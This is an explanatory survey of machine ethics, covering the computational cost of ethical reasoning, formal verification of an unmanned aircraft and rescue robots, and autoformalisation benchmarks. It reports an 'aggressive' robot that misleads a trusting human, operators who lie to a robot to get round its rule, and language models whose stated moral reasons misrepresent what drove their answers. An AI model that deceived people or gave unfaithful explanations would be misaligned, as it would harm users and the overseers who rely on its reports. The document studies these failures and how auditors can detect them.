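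All of this assumes that the machine already knows how good each combination would be, but a real coordinator has to predict it. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, together with the probabilities. If the events form a simple chain, a program can calculate the probability of the last one quickly. In general, though, the calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Stenseke reports that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in general.

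Planning is harder still when the machine can't observe everything that matters. R2, for example, can hear a patient complain but can't observe the pain. If R2 plans a fixed number of steps ahead, finding the best policy is intractable because the known methods take far too long in the worst case, and faster hardware helps only a little. If R2 plans with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case correctly, however long it runs or however fast the hardware is.

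Planners can work around the undecidability result. A planner that discounts later rewards can leave out the distant future and still get as close to the best value as its designers like. Planning is also much easier when the current state is always known, as it is for the self-driving car of Svegliato and colleagues, because the time needed then grows polynomially with the number of states. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states.

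### Are rules cheaper than consequences?

Rule-based ethics avoids these problems only in some cases, even though checking a rule seems easier than predicting the future. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) works out what several ethical principles imply for whole plans rather than single actions. A utilitarian who judged each action separately would have to forbid setting a broken bone, because it hurts now and helps only later.

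Their system assigns each action and fact a moral value, which is a negative number if the action or fact is bad. They tried the principles on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The last column of the table gives the results of their 2020 journal article, as Stenseke summarises them.

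| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Pull the lever? | Push the man? | Difficulty of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | Yes | No | Linear time |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harm | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | the agent could not have reached a better final state | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |

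To check a plan against deontology, the program reads through the plan once and looks up the value of each action. A plan with twice as many actions takes about twice as long to check.

The do-no-harm check takes more work because harm can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a plan includes two drugs, either of which would damage the patient's liver. Leaving out only one wouldn't prevent the damage, so the program has to consider leaving out both. In general it may have to consider every subset of the actions, and a plan of 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ subsets. The program can quickly confirm that leaving out a given subset would have avoided the harm, but establishing that no such subset exists is slow, as is typical of co-NP-complete problems.

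Checking a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to compare the plan's final state with everything else the agent could have brought about. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known method solves them in polynomial time. The check is this hard even though the program already has the plan and doesn't need to search for a good one.

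Deontology is fast in this system because people have already judged the actions. The program rejects pushing the man because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a value of −1, and it accepts pulling the lever because they gave pulling a value of 0. If they had given both actions a value of −1, the program would reject both just as quickly.

Reasoning with rules also becomes harder when the logic is rich enough to express them well. Formulas that begin "for every robot x and every human y", like the one for Asimov's first law, belong to first-order logic, and no program can decide for every such formula whether it is valid. If a proof exists, a suitable prover will eventually find it, but if there is none, the prover may search forever. A hospital robot that waits for a proof therefore also needs a time limit. The operators that Bringsjord and colleagues used for the hospital were built by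 Horty on a logic of agency, and Stenseke reports a similar result for part of that logic. Stenseke also describes a deontic logic with defeasible rules in which reasoning is tractable. However, its formulas can contain only simple statements and their negations, so a hospital would have to write a separate rule for each patient where first-order logic needs only one.

The machine has to justify some rules for itself. Some philosophers say that a good rule is one that would benefit everybody if everybody followed it. In game theory, the nearest equivalent is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If people can coordinate through a signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, a program can find an equilibrium in polynomial time for many kinds of games, but finding the best one is usually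 still NP-hard. The Kantian programs of Olson and Singh avoid this difficulty because they test one maxim at a time for contradictions instead of searching for the best rule.

### How many examples would a learner need?

A machine that learns its ethics has to do most of the work during training. Stenseke gives a standard formula from learning theory for the number of examples, n, that will be enough:

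n = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate its designers will accept, and δ is the highest probability they will accept that the learned rule exceeds that rate. The formula assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates and that the learner picks a rule that fits all its examples.

Suppose each case consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, and the designers want 99 percent confidence that the learned rule makes at most 5 percent errors. If they assume that the right rule is a simple checklist, where each fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, there are 3²⁰ possible rules and about 530 examples are enough. If they allow any rule, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples. That is more than the roughly one million different cases, because a learner that excludes no rules in advance can't infer anything about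 one case from another.

So the designers have to narrow the candidate rules before the learning starts, which Stenseke considers the real difficulty with moral learning. Assuming that the right rule is a checklist is already an ethical claim that somebody has to defend. But the formula poorly predicts what large neural networks can do, and Stenseke acknowledges that they generalise much better than existing theory can explain.

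### What the theorems rule out

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible if P ≠ NP. This is correct, but hospitals have never had perfect decision-makers, and there are several reasons to think the results matter less in practice.

The theorems are about worst cases, so they show that some inputs are very hard, but those in a hospital may not be. Many real problems are also small. With four possible acts, the coordinator has only 15 combinations to check. Other problems are hard only because of one feature of the input, such as how densely the causes are connected, and are manageable when that feature stays low.

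Designers can also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Stenseke objects that they then have to say how good is good enough. The example given is a problem whose best solution is worth 100 and whose best approximation is worth 50. If those numbers are lives, the approximation would be hard to defend to the relatives of the other 50. The objection has some force, but it applies to any decision people make under time pressure, with or without a computer.

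Computational complexity is a weak reason to prefer learned or human judgment to formal rules, because it limits all three. A neural network runs on an ordinary computer, so it faces the same limits, and people can't compare 10¹⁵ combinations in their heads. Stenseke suggests using tractability to test moral theories, on the grounds that a theory gives people no useful guidance if they couldn't possibly do the calculation it requires.

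Approximation weakens the guarantee that supporters of the formal route offer. A planner that stops early can't guarantee that it has found the best plan, but it can still guarantee that its plan breaks no rule, as long as the rule takes little computation to check. This favours designs in which simple prohibitions remove some plans and an approximate search chooses among the rest. Stenseke notes that machine ethicists often combine the theories in this way, with deontology in a fairly small supporting role.

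### Knowing which consequences matter

Even a rule that takes no time to check can fail if the robot doesn't realise the rule applies. Briggs's *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* illustrates this with a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The room contains several towers, and the red one belongs to somebody who isn't there.

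If the operator says "knock down the red tower", the robot refuses. But if the operator tells it to turn until it faces the red tower and then go straight, it will drive through the cans, because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with "knock down". A programmer can add one, but then the operator can send the robot into another tower that falls onto the red one. If the robot can also throw or repaint things, the programmer needs many more rules.

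Adding all of them creates the opposite problem. A robot that works through every consequence of every movement may never move, even though most of those consequences have nothing to do with the red tower. The difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts are relevant to what it is doing, without first examining all the irrelevant ones, is what philosophers call the frame problem. Briggs imagines a military robot that, while an enemy attacks, calculates millions of ways its operators might be misusing it.

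The operator can also lie. A trusting robot will knock down the red tower if the operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is green. If the programmer makes the robot trust its own sensors instead, the operator can say the owner has given the tower away. Briggs then considers a robot that stops believing anybody who gives it a forbidden order. This robot is hard to trick, but it becomes useless as soon as an honest user mixes up two towers, because it won't believe the user's explanation.

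Briggs would prefer a robot that questions the order. If told to go straight, it would point out that this will knock down the red tower, and an operator who had forgotten about the tower could apologise. This helps with honest mistakes, but the robot still has to know that the tower will fall and judge whether the operator's answer is sincere. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed letting an identified person override the robot's ethical software. That would get the robot moving again, but it would also give the decision back to a human, who might have bad intentions.

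Briggs wrote about robots whose everyday knowledge consisted of hand-written rules. Language models now contain much of this knowledge, and could probably predict what happens when a robot drives into a tower of cans. In a purely formal system, however, people have to supply these facts for each new domain.

### The work of writing a specification

A new domain needs its own code, ontology and facts, and sometimes a different logic. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a three-layer framework intended to make this work more reusable. The bottom layer contains the logic, the middle one an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and the top one the application.

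One example is a smart home that handles personal data all day and must comply with European data protection law. The software that runs the house proposes an action, and a separate ethical reasoner checks it against the theory in the middle layer before the house carries it out. A second application under the same law could reuse the two lower layers. A hospital could reuse the logic but would need its own theory.

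The method defines every logic inside a single, very expressive one called higher-order logic. "Possibly P", for example, becomes "there is an accessible world in which P is true", which higher-order logic can state directly. Existing theorem provers can then work with the new logic, so nobody has to build one for it. Higher-order logic is undecidable, but Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often didn't hinder their experiments. They formalised part of the data protection law and an ambitious ethical theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Their experience is some evidence that worst-case theorems can be a poor guide to how well a method works in practice.

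Being able to change the logic is useful because simple deontic logics handle some common rules badly. For example, data protection law requires companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. The second duty applies only after a company has broken the first, and standard deontic logic has well-known difficulties with duties like this.

LogiKEy reduces the work but doesn't eliminate it. Because the layers depend on one another, designers may have to revise the legal theory or even the logic to fix a problem in the smart home, and Benzmüller and colleagues expect several rounds of revision. People who work on the bottom layer need a good command of higher-order logic. Students from bachelor's to doctoral level have completed projects with the method, which suggests that it can be learned, but a hospital would still have to find or train such people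 before it could start writing rules.

### Can a language model write the formulas?

Autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements, could take over much of this work. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tested it on 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of bioethics. In one, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises include a duty to respect autonomy and the claim that promoting well-being is good, and the conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. The explanation is that a refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but a confused refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains.

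A language model translated the premises, explanation and conclusion into formulas. Software checked that the formulas were grammatical and didn't contradict one another, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. The theorem prover Isabelle then looked for a proof. If Isabelle didn't find one, the model received the step that failed and revised the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues ran the procedure with two language models and four logics: first-order logic, standard deontic logic and two richer deontic logics.

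GPT-4o with standard deontic logic performed best, succeeding in 80 of 103 cases (77.67 percent). First-order logic produced fewer grammatical errors but fewer successful proofs. It did best on commonsense reasoning, while the deontic logics did best on ethics, so the best logic depended on the domain. GPT-4o was about 20 months old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and newer models might well do better.

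A success here shows only that the model found an explanation that implies a conclusion fixed in advance, and it could keep rewriting the explanation until it did. In the fever case, one revision was supposed to connect the patient's lack of competence more clearly to the obligation to treat, but the ethical question is whether that connection holds. A model that is allowed to add premises can also build a valid argument for a bad conclusion, so a person would have to check the premises it added.

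A better test is to give the model fixed rules and see whether it gets the right answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) does this with 6,232 tasks about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. These legal and commercial rules should be easier to formalise than moral ones, because somebody has already written them out in detail. An earlier version of the tax tasks came with the statute already translated into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In DeonticBench, the model has to write the whole program from about 6,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of statute and a case description of fewer than 100 tokens.

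Dou and colleagues compared three methods. The model either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program from instructions alone, or wrote one after seeing worked examples. The table gives the best score among eight general-purpose models on a subset of especially hard tasks.

| Hard tasks | Number | Best score with Prolog | Best direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax | 35 | 44.4 | 41.2 |
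| Airline baggage fees | 80 | 90.8 | 37.8 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | 30 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 65.9 | 71.5 |
| Housing law | 78 | 46.8 | 32.1 |

For tax calculations and baggage fees, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the rest it is macro-F1, which averages performance on the two possible answers so that a model can't do well by always giving the more common one. With so few tasks, most of the gaps in the table are too small to tell us much, but the gap for baggage fees is very large. Writing a program helps when the answer is a long calculation from explicit rules. The results don't show that it helps with immigration appeals, where the model has to weigh several legal criteria.

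The baggage result also depended on the worked examples. Without them, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 90.8 to 18.5 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.8 to 5.7. If this is typical, people applying the method to a new domain would still have to prepare some good formalisations by hand, though far fewer than if they wrote them all. It may not be typical, because on tax calculations the same kind of help lowered o3's score from 44.4 to 15.2.

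The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and companies released stronger ones later in 2026, so the scores show what models could do early that year, not a limit on autoformalisation. The kind of mistake may matter for longer than the scores. Many of the failures were Prolog programs that ran without an error message but gave the wrong answer. A program can also contain mistakes and still give the right answer. When Dou and colleagues generated the benchmark's reference programs, they accepted those that ran cleanly and matched the known answer, so a program with two mistakes that cancelled each other out would have passed.

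## What can an auditor check, and what does a proof leave open?

An unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. Runway lights line both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The software has to pick a direction, and somebody will later want to know why it picked that one.

Regulators assume that a human pilot will break the rules of the air if that is the only way to save a life. They can't assume this about software, so *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that can break the rules, and attempts to prove that the program does so only when every other option is at least as bad.

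### How the aircraft ranks its options

Normally the aircraft follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, the program requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner returns each plan with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations.

| Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) | Worst rank |
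|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The program compares the worst violations first, so the aircraft turns left, even though that plan violates two concerns and going straight violates only one. If two plans tie on the worst violation, the program compares the others. In another example, the aircraft is low on fuel and could land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Both would damage critical infrastructure, but in the field the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, so it lands on the road.

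The program checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how serious or how likely the violation is. It therefore treats a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person the same as a near certainty, if the planner lists that chance at all.

### What the record contains

An auditor who investigates the left turn can check the rule (the ranking of concerns), the facts (the brakes have failed, and the planner has returned three plans with these labels) and the derivation (2 is lower than 3 and 4). This makes it fairly easy to locate a mistake. If a second worker was standing among the lights on the left, the facts were wrong, and engineers need to fix the sensors or the planner. If the auditor thinks the ranking is wrong, the people who approved it are accountable. If the ranking favoured the left turn but the aircraft went right, the program has a bug. If a neural network had produced only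 the output "left", the auditor would need experiments to find out which of these had happened.

When a system fails a check, the record can also contain a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ends in a violation. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) uses counterexamples to explain decisions in teams of people and drones. In one of its dilemmas, a drone above a football match has a few seconds of battery left and can either come down on the crowd or climb into the path of a small passenger plane. The counterexamples, together with a step-by-step simulation, show why the model refuses or allows an action. These explanations are meant for the AI engineer, and somebody would have to put them in simpler terms for a spectator.

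### Checking every case

A record explains one decision. Dennis and colleagues wanted to know what the aircraft would do in all the cases they had modelled, so they used a model checker, a program that tries to visit every state another program can reach.

People write the property they want as a formula and replace the outside world with a stand-in that can supply any input from a fixed list, such as "the other aircraft is still approaching" or "the other aircraft has gone". The checker runs the program until it needs an input, tries one, continues the run, and later returns to that point to try the next. If it reaches a state where the formula is false, it reports the path that led there. If it explores every reachable state without finding one, the formula holds for every run of the program with those inputs.

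The case they checked has an aircraft approaching head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but after the right turn the other aircraft is still approaching. The planner then offers three plans:

- **Turn left:** violates the rule about turning right (2).
- **Make an emergency landing:** violates the rule about staying above 500 feet (2), and risks a collision with objects on the ground (3) or with an aircraft (4).
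- **Return to base:** risks a collision with an aircraft (4).

The checker went through every order in which these plans might be tried and might succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. The one for objects on the ground looks like this:

always (B concern(objects) → B others_violate([objects, aircraft]))

B means "the program believes", which here means only that the program's database contains the statement. So if the chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground, every other untried plan risks hitting either objects on the ground or an aircraft. Together, the four properties mean that whenever the aircraft violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one that is at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

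These four properties don't guarantee that the aircraft chooses the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed, and the aircraft has to choose between the emergency landing and the return to base. It should return to base, because the landing carries the same risk of hitting an aircraft, plus other risks. But a program that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, since returning to base also violates the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind can establish that the aircraft always chooses the best plan. An auditor should therefore ask what a bad program could do without violating any of the proved properties.

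The team returned to the problem in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, checking four properties took four days this time, compared with about a minute and a half in 2013. How long a check takes depends heavily on what the checker is free to vary. Dennis's slides for a talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, list three approaches the team used. In the most general one, the plans had no names and could violate any combination of concerns. In another, the plans and their consequences were fixed, and the checker varied which plans were available to confirm that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field. In the third, the checker varied whether each plan succeeded.

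Some checks are much faster. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) models an aircraft taxiing around 3 to 40 obstacles, and each query took between 41 and 116 milliseconds. However, "ethical" in this example means following a path without obstacles, and the software removes the forbidden moves before the checking starts. One query checks whether some path lets the aircraft eventually take off, but a positive answer doesn't show that the aircraft can't crash.

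### A robot in the wrong corner

The planner in the aircraft example supplies the ethical labels. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) instead describes a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions itself. Its "consequence engine" simulates each available action, estimates what would happen to the robot and any people nearby, and keeps only the least harmful actions.

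Winfield and others had already tried this with small wheeled robots. One robot had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, while other robots played humans heading towards the hole. The robot could get in their way and make them swerve. It saved the human every time when there was only one, but with two it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

A model checker needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole is sometimes between the robot and the human. But they did prove, for each of the two humans, that if the robot detects that the human is in danger and has a safe path to them, the human never falls in.

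It would be easy to conclude that the robot protects both of them. But when Dennis and colleagues calculated the probabilities for the same model, the first human never fell in and the second fell in about 72 percent of the time. The two results are consistent. The robot's first move is always to a far corner, because that is the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human. The proved property applies only if there is a safe path, and the robot has just moved to a place that doesn't have one. The engine looks only one action ahead, which is the weakness that Svegliato and colleagues pointed out in ethical governors. (The grid is much cruder than the laboratory, so the 72 percent isn't a prediction about physical robots.)

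Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each one lead to any combination of four harms: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole unless it predicts the same for every other action. They also confirmed that, as intended, it treats any harm to a human as worse than any harm to the robot, so the robot would drive into the hole to avoid bumping into somebody. They acknowledge that this ordering is too simple for many situations.

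Another complication for an auditor is that the proof doesn't automatically apply to the program the original robots used. Those robots chose actions by adding up weighted scores. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that verification involved converting those scores into logical comparisons of who suffers and how severely. The verified program was therefore a new one. Dennis cites later work that connected a verified ethical layer to an actual robot.

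### A fair system and an unfair one, with the same predictions

Researchers can also check systems that weren't designed with formal ethics in mind. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, examined COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan approvals. They added operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" to deontic logic to express requirements such as staying fair over time, and used an automated theorem prover to test whether the systems met them. Both systems satisfied some fairness and non-discrimination properties and violated others. The method also produces counterexamples that show how a violation can happen.

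COMPAS is a useful case because people had argued about it for years. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) recounts that ProPublica showed in 2016 that its error rates differed between groups. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS was fair by other measures, including predictive parity, which requires predictions of reoffending to be right equally often for each group.

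An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the system flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 (80 percent) | 16 (80 percent) |
| People who would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, people the system flags anyway | 10 (20 percent) | 4 (5 percent) |

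A flag is right 80 percent of the time in both groups, so the system satisfies predictive parity. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag in group A as in group B. A theorem prover would confirm the first property and find a counterexample to the second, but it can't determine which property a court should care about. Priya and Rao note that formalising a principle can leave out human judgment and the complexity of a situation, and they want the method to support moral deliberation without replacing it.

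### Does this count as manipulation?

The proofs about the aircraft cover only what happens after the planner has labelled the plans. The 2013 study had no real planner, so Dennis and colleagues wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a planner fails to notice a person on the left, the aircraft turns left and hits them, and every proved property is still true. The 2016 paper acknowledges this when it summarises the result as the agent choosing the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

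The brake-failure example contains a small slip of this kind. There are runway lights on both sides, but the list for the right turn doesn't mention airport hardware. The omission doesn't affect the result here, because the risk to the staff member is more serious. If that person had been somewhere else, the incomplete list would have made the right turn look better than the left, when the two were equally bad.

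Labels also depend on context. Dennis and colleagues note that moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. They therefore give each phase of flight its own list of concerns. They assume that the designers know all the phases and that the aircraft is in exactly one of them at a time. If two phases overlapped and their lists contained different concerns, the program might have no way to compare a violation from one list with one from the other.

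Better sensors would help with missing people and runway lights, but not much with a predicate like "this action manipulates the patient". *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes a dilemma in which a care robot discovers that lies and guilt get its patient to exercise. Suppose the hospital's code forbids manipulation, and the robot is considering saying "Your daughter will be so disappointed if you skip this." A nurse might call that encouragement and the patient might call it emotional blackmail, even if they agreed about every fact, including the daughter's feelings.

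The hospital could write a definition of manipulation, but somebody would still have to decide whether the sentence fits it. It could also train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. If the classifier misses one manipulative sentence in a hundred, the robot will sometimes manipulate a patient despite a valid proof that it does not. The logic is as reliable as before, but the guarantee the hospital wants, that the robot won't manipulate patients, is now only as reliable as the classifier.

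### The house that would not evacuate

A verified system can still have a bad specification. Validation is the separate job of checking whether the specification is good. Dennis gives an example of a smart home that would pass verification and fail validation. Its designers assigned a value of 10 to people being safe, −1 to the lights being on and −1 to people leaving the house. The home follows the principle of double effect, a traditional rule which requires that an action's good consequences outweigh its bad ones and that the agent intend none of the bad ones.

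Then a fire breaks out at night. Evacuating would produce far more good than bad. But leaving the house is the means by which people become safe, and on the usual reading of the principle, an agent intends the means it uses. The designers gave leaving a slightly negative value, so the home is not allowed to bring it about on purpose, and nobody gets out. The reasoning contains no mistake. The designers probably chose that value just to stop the home from disturbing people for no reason.

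Dennis suggests some checks that could catch this. Besides proving that a system follows its chosen theory, people can prove "sanity" properties, such as that safety overrides other concerns, and can test scenarios where they are confident of the right answer. Testing for "If there is a fire, evacuate" would have exposed the problem. These checks use verification tools to partly validate the system, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of.

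In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) carried out the two jobs one after the other on a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The robot estimates the risk of harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, then chooses an action to match the risk.

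To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi looked for missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and duplicates, and found none. To validate them, they compared the rules with a reference model prepared with experts in the field. The reference model included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which the robot's rules left out. Dyoub and Lisi added these consequences and ran two test cases. In one, the experts wanted "try again later" to have a degree above 0.7, but the revised rules gave 0.64. So a set of rules with no structural errors still failed twice when people compared it with what they wanted.

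The experts' model is only as good as the experts. Dyoub and Lisi say that the reference could also come from the law or from the moral views of ordinary people, and that each source has its limits. The same difficulty affects the "ethical Turing test", which they attribute to Anderson and colleagues. A machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match. This is a reasonable way to check whether a machine reproduces an ethicist's judgment, but if two ethicists disagree, the machine can pass with one and fail with the other. Its score also depends on who picked the dilemmas.

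*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concluded in 2020 that the field had no objective way to validate its systems. Researchers mostly used well-known dilemmas, especially the trolley problem, and counted a system as successful if it resolved the dilemma in a particular way. A hospital would learn little from the trolley problem about whether its robot treats patients decently. Of the ten implementations the survey compares in detail, only three had been evaluated with users. The survey describes dilemmas as narrow and extreme, but predicts that engineers will keep using them because they need a benchmark and nobody has proposed a better one.

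### Changing one line

Even a specification that everybody approves of can be altered later. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed how little this can take. The experiment was a simple version of a shell game with two humanoid robots, one of which played the human. Two buttons were on the floor, and only the other robot, the assistant, had information about which was correct. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. About once a second, it predicted the result of each option and scored it.

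| Version | What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's result | Points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | The human's result with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

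The three versions differ by one line of code. The aggressive version works because the assistant predicts that the human will trust its advice, which is the same prediction that makes the ethical version helpful.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about unscrupulous manufacturers and about hackers. They consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shutting it down if the confirmation fails, but doubt that this would stop a determined person. They conclude that engineers can't solve the problem alone, and that without laws and oversight, developing ethical robots will make malpractice more likely.

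Their experiment shows that the change is easy, at least in a design that reduces ethics to one number, but it argues less convincingly against building ethical robots. The danger comes from the ability to predict what people will do, which a manufacturer who wanted a cheating robot could develop without any interest in ethics. Putting the ethics in one explicit line of code also helps the auditor, who can compare it with the approved version. A model checker would quickly find a case where the aggressive assistant leaves the human worse off than if it had done nothing. Both checks require the auditor to have access to the software that is actually running.

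The same reversal can happen by accident. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* warns that even a typo could reverse a robot's priorities, and the aircraft paper contains an example. Its text ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as the most serious violation in the brake-failure case (4) and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least serious (1), but the code printed beside it swaps the two numbers. This is presumably a misprint, but an unmanned aircraft running that code would drive into the manned one. A checker would report a counterexample if the auditor wrote the property from the intended order of concerns, but the proof would succeed if the auditor copied the order from the program.

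### The reasons that language models give

A language model can also explain its decisions, usually in a form much easier to read than a proof. But the model generates the explanation as more text, which may have little to do with what produced the decision. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by using three styles of prompt to give 13 models six classic moral dilemmas. In one of these dilemmas, the Heinz dilemma, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife.

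They collected more than 600 responses and had other language models sort them into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At the lowest stages people reason about punishment and self-interest, in the middle about social expectations and rules, and at the highest about abstract principles. About half of adults are at stage 4, and roughly 20 percent are at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' responses, 86 percent were at stages 5 and 6. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, gave mostly stage 5 and 6 responses.

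Kasat and colleagues then compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two matched fairly well overall, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for two large models trained for reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suspect that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning in training without learning the reasoning itself, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

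The study is only weak evidence for that. The judges were language models with similar training, and no people checked their classifications. Companies train models to talk about rights and avoiding harm, and that kind of talk counts as top-stage reasoning on Kohlberg's scale, so high scores may mean very little. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Comparing reasons with choices is also difficult, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and two people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. It isn't obvious what it means for a choice to belong to stage 3.

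More direct evidence comes from changing something that influences a model's answer and seeing whether the model's explanation mentions it. Kasat and colleagues cite two such studies. Turpin and others (2023) found that models' step-by-step explanations can misrepresent what led to their answers, and Chen and others (2025) found the same in reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

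The aircraft program does better on this kind of test. If somebody deletes "collision with people" from the list for the right turn, the aircraft turns right, because the program has no other basis for its decision. The derivation faithfully explains the decision even when the ranking is foolish or the labels are wrong. That advantage shrinks if a language model supplies the labels. The auditor then has to ask why the model decided that a sentence wasn't manipulative, and the explanation may again sound plausible without being the real reason.

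An auditor can also check a learned system's behaviour instead of relying on its explanations. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) developed one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that modifies its policy to meet them. They demonstrated both on toy grid worlds and on finite models that approximate the decisions of neural networks. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI's development. For a chatbot, the hard part would be building the finite model, because its states would have to represent everything a user might say.

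## Can autonomy, privacy and dignity be written as rules?

Supporters of formal ethics say it can build respect for persons into a machine. This requires a definition of respect precise enough for a program to check. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of autonomy, privacy and dignity. Each handles some cases that cruder rules get wrong, but each also has gaps that hospital staff would probably soon notice.

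### Autonomy as room for other people's plans

Suppose a patient refuses a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the machine that reminded him to take it has to decide whether to tell a supervisor. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who built early software for such cases, scored each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. As Hooker and Kim explain in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), telling the supervisor might score 0, 1 and −2 on these three criteria, and keeping quiet 0, −1 and 2. The software then looks for a principle that reproduces ethicists' verdicts, and their verdict here is to keep quiet.

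Hooker and Kim object to measuring autonomy on the same scale as benefits. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If each shareholder's gain counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy must count as −10,001 to rule this out. With only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. But the value of her autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people benefit from violating it.

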